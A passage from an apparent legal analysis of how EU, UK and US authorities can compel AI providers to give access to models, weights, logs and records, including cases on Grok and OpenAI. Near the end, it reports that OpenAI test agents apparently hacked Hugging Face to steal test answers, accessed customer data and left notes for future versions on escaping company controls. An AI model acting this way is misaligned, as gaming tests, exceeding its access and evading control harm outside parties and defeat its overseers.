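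The European Commission may request access to the model through an API (an interface through which software sends it requests) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted in July 2026, this access may extend to source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is answering. It can include every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The provider must remove technical constraints that would materially hinder the evaluation.

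Speed is one such constraint, and the Commission may set minimum requirements for it. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Testers need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. At one answer per second, this takes just over eight hours. If the provider caps them at 1,000 answers a day, it takes a month.

The Commission may also require a provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could learn the questions and train the model to pass them. The provider then has no record of its own if it later disputes the results. It can see the evidence only after the Commission has issued preliminary findings, when it receives the documents they mention, with confidential passages removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally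 see the rest of the file on condition that they do not share it with the company.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The experts must have adequate security, and the provider may object to them in writing. These conditions could be hard to meet, because many people who can test advanced models have worked for the laboratories. Christoph described both the pool of qualified evaluators and the AI Office's own unit as small, and cited a recommendation that the office should have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

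Unlike an inspection, an evaluation does not depend on where the computers are. The Commission can order a provider in San Francisco to give testers in Brussels access to its model. If the provider refuses, the Commission cannot send police and has to rely on fines and its power to restrict the model in the EU.

### Corrective measures and fines: Articles 93 and 101

*Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although this is called a request, a provider that ignores it can be fined. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if it has initial evidence of an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage. A provider that withholds safety documents therefore risks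 a temporary ban as well as a fine.

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's main rules, failing to answer a request for information, giving a misleading answer, ignoring a corrective measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but that figure comes from the Act's separate rules on AI systems.

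For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine under the AI Act is €300 million, three times the fine for ignoring a binding request under the Digital Services Act. But the Digital Services Act also allows daily penalties against platforms. Article 101 of the AI Act does not authorise them against model providers, though it mentions them when it explains how to calculate the amount. A model provider that has decided to accept a fine therefore has less reason to comply quickly than a platform does.

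The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. Each request for information restarts the five-year time limit, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding any time the case spends in court.

### Chatbots and other products built on a model

The AI Act treats a model and the product built on it separately. ChatGPT is an "AI system" that runs on OpenAI's models. Under *Article 75*, the AI Office has sole responsibility for most systems that come from the same company or group as the model, and for systems that form part of a designated very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT and the version of Grok in X meet both conditions.

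The AI Office has many powers over these systems that it lacks over models. The AI Omnibus added them in a new article, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. The Office's officials have much the same inspection powers as the Commission has under the Digital Services Act, and they can order a company to keep documents and provide access to its system. Daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover are available here too. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

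A company need not answer a simple request about its AI system, as under the Digital Services Act. Agence Europe reported during the negotiations that the member states had added this exemption. Article 91, which covers models, has no such exemption.

The Office can use its inspection powers only to enforce the rules on systems, which at present are mainly the Act's prohibitions and its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people when they are talking to a machine. A prohibition that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if that outcome is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The AI Office could inspect X's European offices to check Grok's filters against this rule. It would have to gather its own evidence, however, because the AI Omnibus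 lets the Commission use information from a Digital Services Act case under the AI Act only if the company agrees.

National market surveillance authorities supervise most other AI systems. *Article 74* gives them full access to the documentation of "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for recruitment and credit scoring, and to the data providers used to train and test them. An authority can get source code only if it shows that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that tests and documents have proved insufficient. If the system runs on another company's model and the authority cannot get information about that model, the authority can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

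These rights will have little practical use for some time, because national authorities have almost no high-risk requirements to check the code against yet. The AI Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

### Which laws cover model weights

The Commission's July regulation on evaluations is the only EU text discussed so far that explicitly lets an authority request model weights. The draft already covered them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. A provider might still challenge the regulation, because the Commission may use such a regulation to fill in the details of the Act but not to give itself new powers, and Article 92 mentions only source code. The Act's open-source exemption does mention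 "weights", which suggests that lawmakers did not regard them as part of source code.

Technical usage supports the provider on this point. Source code is a set of instructions that people or their AI tools write, whereas weights are the output of training and are stored in separate files. But the Commission does not need the term "source code" to include weights. Article 92 entitles it to access "the general-purpose AI model", with source code as one example of the means, and a model consists largely of its weights. The Commission's argument seems stronger, though no court has yet ruled on it.

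The other laws use general terms, and whether these include weights depends on the purpose of the investigation:

| Law | What it lets the authority obtain | Does this include weights? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, evaluation of models | Access to the model by any appropriate technical means | Yes, by name in the 2026 regulation |
| AI Act, inspection of AI systems | Data and other material relevant to the inspection, with copies | Probably, if officials can reach them from premises in the EU |
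| AI Act, high-risk systems | Documentation, training and test data, source code | Not on the ordinary meaning of these terms |
| Digital Services Act | Access to databases and algorithms | Arguable; supervised tests may be enough |
| GDPR | Personal data, and information the authority needs | Possibly, if the model contains personal data |
| Cybercrime Convention | Computer data, including programs | Yes, if they are evidence of the offence |
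| US federal search warrant | Property, including information | Yes, if the warrant describes them |

The GDPR entry depends on whether a model contains personal data, which is an unsettled technical question. Models can sometimes repeat passages from their training data, including facts about real people. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. If a model does contain personal data, an authority's right to "all personal data" arguably covers the weights. Even then, testing what the model reveals would usually be more informative than examining the weights directly.

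In criminal cases, the Cybercrime Convention defines computer data broadly enough to cover any file a computer can process. A warrant for all data on a server would literally include any weights stored there, but a court might find it too broad. A warrant for messages about Grok's image filters would not include the weights. Investigators who want weights should therefore name the model and version in their application and explain how the weights relate to the offence. They also have to find a copy, and a sales office in Europe is unlikely to have one.

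### What a copy adds to supervised testing

A provider can give officials access to a model's weights without handing over a copy, by loading the model on its own computers and letting them run it, examine its internal workings and even modify it there. The Commission's regulation requires the access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, and Article 78 of the AI Act limits authorities to data that is strictly necessary. To justify demanding a copy, the Commission would therefore have to explain why testing on the provider's computers was not enough.

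Investigators could have good reasons to want their own copy of a model's weights. They would not need to trust the company to have loaded the right version. They could keep testing after the company withdraws the model, goes bankrupt or stops cooperating, and a defendant's expert could repeat the tests years later. They could also retrain the copy to remove its learned refusals and test what it can do without them, though a provider could let officials do this on its own machines.

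An investigator who has the weights but not the system prompt and filters might generate an illegal image that the service would have blocked, or fail to reproduce one that it supplied. Repeating a request for child sexual abuse material can itself be a crime. The AI Omnibus recognises national exceptions for authorities that generate such material in criminal investigations, and for testing whether a system complies with the new ban.

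The main argument against taking a copy is the risk of theft. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in under five hours. Nobody can take stolen weights back, and the thief can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Providers of models with systemic risk must protect them against theft, and an authority that holds a copy gives thieves another target, possibly with weaker defences than the laboratory's. For a dangerous model, this risk will usually outweigh what investigators gain from having a copy.

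A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, reduces the need for a copy of the weights. If even one number in the file changes, the hash changes too. If a provider gives the authority a hash of the weights at the start of an investigation, officials can check months later that they are testing the same model. The hash does not prove that this model was in public use on the day of the incident, so officials also need the company's deployment records.

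A prosecutor has a better case for obtaining a copy of the weights when the company itself is the suspect, because the company could hand over the wrong file from the start. If the provider has published the weights, investigators can download them, and secrecy is no longer a concern.

### Orders to delete a model

Some authorities have ordered companies to destroy models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done so in several settlements. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent. The FTC reasoned that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had obtained unlawfully.

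These orders are remedies and do not give the authority a right to examine the model. The FTC reached its conclusions from other evidence, and the companies deleted the models themselves without giving the FTC a copy. So an authority that can order deletion may have no power to obtain the weights. The AI Office can inspect a model's weights, but Article 93 gives it no express power to order their destruction. If a model is withdrawn from the EU market, the provider can still keep it and offer it elsewhere. The AI Office has a stronger remedy for AI systems, because the EU's general product safety rules allow authorities to have a non-compliant product destroyed or made inoperable.

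Deleting a model also destroys evidence. If prosecutors were investigating what a model had done and a data protection authority ordered the company to erase it, they would lose the chance to test it. They would need to tell the authority about their case, and either obtain a preservation order or test the model, before the company complied.

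## UK powers: the Online Safety Act and the Information Commissioner

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its regulators rely on laws that Parliament passed for other purposes. The main one is the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces. Like the Digital Services Act, it applies to particular kinds of service, and chatbots only partly fit those categories.

### Which chatbots the Act covers

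Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Act regulates "user-to-user" services, where people can see each other's material, as well as search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

Coverage can also vary within one product. If Grok makes an image in a public reply on X, the Act's rules on illegal content apply because other users can see it. They do not apply if someone makes the same image in the standalone Grok app, without a web search or any way to share it with other users there. Ofcom therefore concluded that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. Under a separate duty, the provider must use age checks to keep children away from pornographic images. In February, Ofcom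 was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks.

Ofcom had already used the pornography rules against another chatbot company. According to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026), it opened a case in January against Novi, whose AI companion characters had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK. Such a case is about whether children could get in, so the relevant records are those of the age checks, and what the chatbot said to adults is largely irrelevant.

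Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. Users can be prosecuted under this change, but it does not bring chatbots under Ofcom's supervision. On 8 December, the government began a seven-week consultation on closing that gap (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The proposals would let Ofcom enforce the illegal-content rules against conversational AI, media generators and coding tools, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026). The consultation runs until late January, so new rules cannot take effect before 2027.

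Ministers are also seeking a power over AI companies that does not depend on the type of service they provide. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October ministers proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, under which the government would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain will have a power closer to the AI Act's model evaluations than any in the Online Safety Act.

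### Information notices

The gap limits which companies have safety duties, but it restricts information gathering much less. Under section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom may send an information notice, a binding written demand, to anyone who appears to have, or be able to obtain or generate, information it needs for its online safety work. Ofcom can therefore require xAI to answer questions about Grok on X, even though it cannot investigate the standalone Grok app for illegal images. It can also send notices to a cloud company or an outside testing firm, which the Commission cannot do under the AI Act. Ofcom does not have to suspect a breach, because it may also use notices for research and for drafting codes of practice.

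Ofcom's notice must specify the information, the reason for the demand, the form of the answer, the deadline and the consequences of not complying. Ofcom can ask for answers at regular intervals and for documents held abroad, as long as the demand is proportionate. According to its *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025), Ofcom usually sends a draft first so that the company can comment. It may skip this step if it fears the company would destroy documents.

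Ofcom can ask X for every version of Grok's system prompt, as the Commission can under the Digital Services Act. It can also require the company, or a current or former officer, to explain each one.

The Act lets Ofcom ask how a named individual used a service, which could include a log of every request that one X account made to Grok. Ofcom expects to need users' personal data only occasionally, because its job is to examine a company's systems rather than individual users. It is more likely to ask how many times a day people requested a sexualised image of a real person and how often Grok complied. Ofcom can require X to count these even if it has never done so, because the power extends to generating information, which goes further than a production order under the Cybercrime Convention. However, X could not count conversations it had already deleted.

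Providers must create and keep risk assessments whether or not they are under investigation. X's duty to assess the risk of illegal content began in March 2025, so by January 2026 it should have had an assessment to hand over. Ofcom can also ask for the drafts, test results and staff messages behind it, and can open a case about the assessment itself. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026), the regulator opened proceedings on 6 October over whether Meta had failed in its duties to assess the risks of illegal content and the risks to children.

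After a child's death, Ofcom can also collect records for a coroner, including what the child saw and wrote on a regulated service and how the service's algorithms contributed to what the child saw. Ofcom could not use this power to obtain a teenager's private conversation with a chatbot that the Act does not cover.

The Act also allows Ofcom to share information it obtains with foreign regulators that the UK government has listed, including for criminal investigations connected with those regulators' work. The recipient may not use the information for another purpose or pass it on without Ofcom's consent or a court order.

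### Tests and remote viewing

An information notice can require a company to run a test and report the results. Ofcom sets the conditions and may supply the test data. For example, it could write 2,000 requests to undress people in photographs, have X submit them to Grok with the current system prompt and filters, and have X repeat the test after changing the filters. Ofcom generally expects companies to report such results as totals or percentages. If Grok complied with 40 of the 2,000 requests, X would report 2%. To find out whether those 40 requests shared a wording that gets past the filters, Ofcom would need the individual answers as well.

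A company that runs its own test might use a stricter system prompt than its customers get. Ofcom can reduce this risk by requiring the company to let an authorised official watch remotely in real time, usually by screen sharing. Ofcom must give the company at least seven days' notice, and the company does not need premises in the UK. The guidance also mentions password-protecting test data. If Ofcom gave the company the password only when the test began, staff could not prepare the model for the questions.

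Ofcom can send a remote viewing notice only to the provider of a regulated service or to a company that helps run the service or provides access to it. xAI can probably receive one because it supplies the model behind Grok on X. Ofcom officials may watch the system but not operate it, whereas under the AI Act the Commission's testers can query a model directly. Ofcom expects to use remote viewing mainly in serious or complex cases.

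The Online Safety Act's information powers do not mention model weights. The word "information" is broad enough to include a file of weights, but Ofcom would have to show that demanding a copy was proportionate. That would be difficult because Ofcom can instead order the company to test the model and can watch the test.

### Named managers, outside experts and interviews

Ofcom can require a provider to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure that it complies with an information notice. This power exists because large companies often answer regulators through lawyers or public affairs staff who do not control the records. The manager must play a significant role in how the company meets its duties under the Act. At an AI company, the right person would be someone who can order engineers to search the logs and retrieve old system prompts. Ofcom considers the company's record of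 cooperation when deciding whether to ask for a name.

For technical questions, Ofcom can commission a report from a "skilled person", an independent expert. It can appoint the expert itself or require the company to do so, and the company pays either way. The Act allows this when Ofcom is examining a possible breach or believes a provider may be at risk of one. An expert could examine whether Grok's filters could block the images that appeared in January, and whether X's risk assessment described those filters correctly. The company's current and former staff and its relevant contractors must give the expert reasonable help.

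Ofcom can require interviews only after it has opened an investigation. It can then summon the provider's officers and employees, and anyone who held such a position at the relevant time, even if they live abroad. They may bring a lawyer. This power is much stronger than the Commission's under the Digital Services Act. The provider of X is X Internet Unlimited Company, so Ofcom could not summon an engineer who wrote Grok's system prompt but worked only for xAI. It could still send xAI an information notice, or appoint a skilled person whom xAI would have to help if xAI supplies services to X.

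### Entry, inspection and audit

Schedule 12 of the Act allows Ofcom to enter business premises that a provider uses for its service, but not homes. Without a warrant, it must give at least seven days' written notice. Officials can then watch the service in operation, inspect documents and equipment, take copies, and require anyone present to explain a document or say where it is. The notice period makes these visits less useful for finding staff messages, because someone could delete them before officials arrive.

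To get a warrant, Ofcom must satisfy a justice of the peace that there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach and that relevant material is on the premises. It must also show a reason for needing the warrant, such as a refusal to admit its officials, an earlier demand that the company ignored, urgency, or a risk that advance notice would defeat the purpose of the visit. Ofcom then has a month to use the warrant and normally arrives unannounced. Its officials may use reasonable force, bring technical experts, search the premises and seize documents or equipment.

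The warrant also covers electronic information "which can be accessed from the premises". If an employee in London can open the conversation database, officials can require a copy even if the servers are in the United States, a point the Digital Services Act leaves open. But if only engineers in California have permission to open the logs, officials will not get them with a warrant for the London office.

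An audit relies more on the company's staff, who must show officials the documents, explain them and demonstrate how the systems work. Ofcom can charge the company for the reasonable costs of the audit. It can use an audit to examine a past breach or to assess the risk of a future one. Because a company has at least 28 days to prepare, an audit is better suited to checking whether a risk assessment matches the product than to finding records that somebody wants to hide.

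Ofcom describes the threshold for using its entry and audit powers as high and expects to use them rarely.

### Offences and penalties

The Act makes it a crime to obstruct these powers in various ways. The heaviest sentences are for deceiving Ofcom or destroying evidence, as section 113 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* provides:

| Conduct | Example at an AI company | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
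| Ignoring an information notice | The company does not send the system prompts | Fine |
| Knowingly or recklessly giving false information in reply to a notice | It reports a refusal rate that it knows is wrong | Two years in prison |
| Encrypting information so that Ofcom cannot understand it | It sends the logs but deliberately withholds the key | Two years in prison |
| Destroying, suppressing or altering required information to keep it from Ofcom | Staff rewrite a risk assessment before sending it | Two years in prison |
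| Missing a compulsory interview without a reasonable excuse, or lying in one | A former safety engineer ignores the summons | Fine |

If a company names a manager in response to a notice, that manager commits an offence by failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent the company's offence. The manager faces up to two years in prison if the company lied, encrypted information or destroyed it, and a fine if it only failed to answer. A manager who did not know they had been named has a defence. Other officers are also liable if they agreed to the company's offence or it resulted from their neglect.

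The offences of ignoring a notice, lying in reply to one, and encrypting or destroying information apply only to the provider of the regulated service. If xAI ignored a notice about Grok on X, it would face civil enforcement rather than prosecution for these offences.

Ofcom also has to choose between fining and prosecuting. It can prosecute a company for ignoring a notice only if it has formally found a breach, the company has missed the new deadline, and Ofcom has not fined it. Once Ofcom fines a company for failing to comply with a notice, it can no longer prosecute the named manager for not preventing the failure, which weakens the threat of personal liability.

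The maximum civil penalty is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once that revenue exceeds £180 million. The same maximum applies to ignoring a notice and to breaching the safety duties. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, all of it qualifying, the limit would be €1 billion, ten times the maximum fine for ignoring a binding request under the Digital Services Act. Ofcom can also impose daily penalties, and can pursue a parent company, another company in the group or an individual who controls the provider.

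Actual penalties have been much smaller. On 4 September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000, one six-hundredth of the £18 million limit, for failing to respond to a binding information request. This was one case against a pornography site, so it is a poor guide to what Ofcom would demand from a large AI company. Failing to respond did not protect the provider from the larger fine, because anyone could visit the site and see that it had no age checks. Outsiders cannot inspect an AI company's logs or internal risk assessments, so a company that withheld them might prevent Ofcom from proving the main breach. To deter companies from withholding information, the fine for doing so would have to be close to the fine for the breach itself.

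### Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. xAI replied on 9 January, and Ofcom asked it to urgently clarify what steps it was taking to protect UK users. The week after the investigation began, Ofcom sent X its first binding information requests and has sent more since.

In February and March, Ofcom also tested Grok on X through accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). Such testing does not depend on the company's answers, and officials see what an ordinary user would see. But by then X had told Ofcom it had taken measures to address the problem. The tests could show whether those measures worked, but Ofcom needs the logs, old system prompts and filter settings to establish what Grok did in early January.

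Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a case page updated on 14 October, describes an "extensive amount of information" that the regulator gathered with its formal powers. The evidence showed that, in certain circumstances, users who had not proved they were adults could still see pornography on X, a problem that had little to do with Grok. X changed its systems after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making any findings, and kept the right to return to it.

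The rest of the investigation concerns illegal content, including whether X properly assessed the risks and how it handles users' reports and complaints. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. If Ofcom's own evidence confirms this, X will find it harder to argue that its measures were adequate.

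Separately, X promised in May to give Ofcom performance data every three months for a year on how it handles illegal hate and terrorist content (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom noted in its October update, *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026), that X had submitted its first report. X met its targets for reviewing complaints more quickly, but Ofcom remained concerned about how well it removes such material. An information notice could have required the same data at regular intervals, with criminal penalties for false figures.

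By early December, Ofcom had not announced a provisional decision against X, though in October it had promised another update before the end of the year. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must set out its evidence and let X respond before making a final decision. In the most serious cases of continuing breach, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

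### The Information Commissioner

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, can examine the standalone Grok app as well as Grok on X, because the UK's version of the GDPR, which it kept after leaving the EU, applies to personal data whatever kind of service handles it. MLex's *X, X.AI face parallel UK probes over Grok* reported that both X and xAI face investigation.

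The ICO announced its investigation on 3 February 2026. Ofcom described the investigation as covering both the development and the deployment of Grok. The ICO is examining whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had safeguards against harmful manipulated images. Unlike the Irish authority, the ICO is covering development and deployment in one investigation, so it can compare what xAI's developers knew about the photographs in the training data with the filters they later built.

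The Information Commissioner's main investigative powers come from the Data Protection Act 2018. The Commissioner can issue an information notice to require answers to written questions, including from people outside the company when investigating a suspected breach. An assessment notice can require a company to let officials enter its premises, examine documents and equipment, watch how it processes data, and interview staff who are willing. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added powers closer to Ofcom's, including the power to demand specific documents, compel interviews and require expert reports at the company's expense. The Commissioner can also apply to a judge for a search warrant.

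These notices are useful for obtaining the same records as the EU authorities' powers under the GDPR, from uploaded photographs to impact assessments. A company that ignores a notice risks a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lying in reply to an information notice, or destroying information to keep it from the Commissioner after receiving one, is a crime punishable only by a fine, while the same conduct under the Online Safety Act can lead to prison.

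## Civil subpoenas in the United States

Congress has passed no equivalent of the AI Act or the Online Safety Act, so civil investigators in the United States rely mainly on consumer protection law, which forbids companies from deceiving the public or treating it unfairly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal version, and state attorneys general enforce their states' versions. These laws apply to almost any business, so investigators don't have to establish first whether a service like ChatGPT is a search engine. They need a theory of how the company misled or harmed people, and that theory determines which records they request.

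### The civil investigative demand

The FTC's main tool is the civil investigative demand, a civil subpoena that lets a US agency require documents, written answers or testimony before any lawsuit. Newspapers usually call it a subpoena. According to the advertisers' association ANA (2025), the FTC's consumer protection staff may use only this form of subpoena to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. Unlike an ordinary subpoena, it can require a company to write answers, so the FTC could ask a laboratory how often its agents had left their test environment, even if no document gave the total.

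Section 20 of the FTC Act lets the FTC issue a civil investigative demand whenever it has reason to believe that someone may have relevant material or information. The recipient does not have to be suspected of wrongdoing, so the FTC can also question a cloud company or an outside testing firm. A commissioner must sign each demand, and a Commission resolution must authorise the investigation. In November 2023 the Commission approved a resolution covering AI products and services for ten years, so staff can prepare demands without seeking a new resolution for each company.

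When the FTC demands documents from a company, the U.S. Code requires it to state what conduct it is investigating and which law that conduct may violate. The FTC must also describe each class of documents clearly enough for the company to identify them, and allow a reasonable time to collect them. A request for "every version of the policy on testing models' hacking abilities since January 2025" would probably be clear enough, while a request for "everything about safety" might not be.

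The company's lawyers then negotiate with FTC staff. The two sides might agree on a shorter period, a list of employees whose messages the company will search first, or a sample of conversation logs without account names. The Federal Register's *Rules of Practice* (2012) describes a proposal to require such talks before any formal challenge, and the FTC's *Revisions to Rules of Practice* treats them as already required.

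If the talks fail, the company can petition the Commission to narrow or cancel ("quash") the demand. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Petitions to limit or quash Commission compulsory process* gives it 20 days after service, or less if the documents are due sooner, and 5,000 words for all its objections. The Commission has 40 days to rule. Companies rarely win, since the Commission is judging its own demand. Petitions are normally public, so filing one may reveal the investigation to the company's investors.

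The FTC cannot fine a company for ignoring a demand. It has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and only a company that disobeys the court risks penalties for contempt. The Supreme Court set a lenient test in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950): the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. A company that refuses is therefore more likely to delay the demand than defeat it. It pays no daily penalty while the court decides, unlike a platform that ignores a binding request under the Digital Services Act.

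The FTC can also compel individuals to testify under oath. The U.S. Code requires its demand to give the date, time and place of the testimony and to name the investigator. The witness may bring a lawyer, and the answers are transcribed. Testimony is most useful once investigators have the documents to ask about.

### Section 6(b) studies

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission order companies to file written reports about their business and practices. The Commission does not have to identify a suspected violation, so it can send the same questions to a whole industry. It usually publishes the results in a report, and it can also use what it learns to open cases against individual companies.

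On 11 September 2025 the FTC announced orders of this kind to seven companies that offer chatbots people may treat as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they test for harm to children and teenagers before and after release, how they earn money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and what they do with personal information from conversations. By comparing the seven companies' answers, an investigator can see which one tests least and get a better idea of what is normal in the industry.

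Section 6(b) studies are slow. The FTC sent orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. Section 6(b) suits general questions, such as how companies test companion chatbots. To investigate a particular incident, the FTC would more naturally use a civil investigative demand, which can also require staff messages and sworn testimony.

### State attorneys general

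State attorneys general issue investigative subpoenas under their states' consumer laws. They can act alone or together, with one office serving the subpoena for the group. A state normally has to enforce its subpoena through the courts, and a company based elsewhere may argue that those courts have no authority over it. A company has less reason to resist a large coalition, because it would be refusing many potential plaintiffs at once.

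On 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena for a coalition of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). A source told Reuters that the subpoena covered advertising, methods of keeping users engaged, consumer and health data, minors and older people, the company's models and its internal policies (*OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*, 2026). Harvey also highlighted sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively", the Associated Press (2026) reported.

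Sycophancy and engagement are closely connected. If OpenAI's staff found that a more agreeable version of ChatGPT kept people talking longer but also encouraged their delusions, the test results and records of the decision to release that version would be central evidence. Investigators could use conversation logs to estimate how often ChatGPT encouraged delusions, and advertising records to check whether the company earned more when users stayed longer.

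Florida moved from subpoenas to a lawsuit against OpenAI within two months. In April its attorney general, James Uthmeier, issued subpoenas about how the company handles users' threats to harm themselves or others, and ran a criminal investigation alongside the civil one (GigaLaw's *Florida Attorney General Issues Subpoenas to OpenAI Over Threats*). On 1 June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging in an 83-page complaint that it had ignored internal and external safety warnings, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A group of states filed a further consumer protection case on 14 October.

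### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI was testing the agent's hacking abilities, and the agent apparently broke in to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI did not learn that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion.

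The incident gave attorneys general a reason to ask for records that consumer investigations seldom touch, such as the design of internal tests. On 3 August fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published, listed eleven categories of material to preserve, asked the company to stop such tests until it could run them safely, and demanded protection for whistleblowers. The letter could not compel OpenAI to hand anything over. OpenAI said it would share a technical report with the authorities after finishing its own review (Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026)).

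Alabama, one of the fifteen states, went further and subpoenaed OpenAI on 20 August. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) gave the company 25 days to answer 16 requests, several almost identical to items in the letter. The state demanded the names of everyone involved in the tests, a description of the safety measures, and all records of other unauthorised intrusions by OpenAI's models. It also demanded records of an agent that apparently left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape the company's controls.

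The instructions in Alabama's subpoena make it hard for OpenAI to hide edits or missing documents. The company must supply drafts and earlier versions, along with data such as who last changed each document and when. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must explain who destroyed it, when and why. An employee must swear that the search was diligent and complete and list everyone who helped prepare the answer.

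Alabama also requested "all materials" about the unreleased model, and its definition of documents, read literally, includes a file of model weights. Its delivery instructions, however, concern page images, spreadsheets, databases and email. The state probably wanted reports about the model, and OpenAI would have good grounds to resist handing over the weights in response to such a general request.

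Another request sought a list of every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. Investigators could use it to find the people most likely to contradict the company's official account. But the company would have to compile a register of its own internal critics, which is why the August letter's demand for whistleblower protection matters. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the beginning of October for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them said they had been the contact for evaluators reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

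### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California opened its own investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. The California Attorney General's Office announced the subpoena the next day in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), which linked it to the Hugging Face case. According to Duball, OpenAI said on the day of service that it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations.

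Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, which in California law means interfering with rights the community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If the subpoenas covered the 100 incident notices, those notices alone should have made a larger file.

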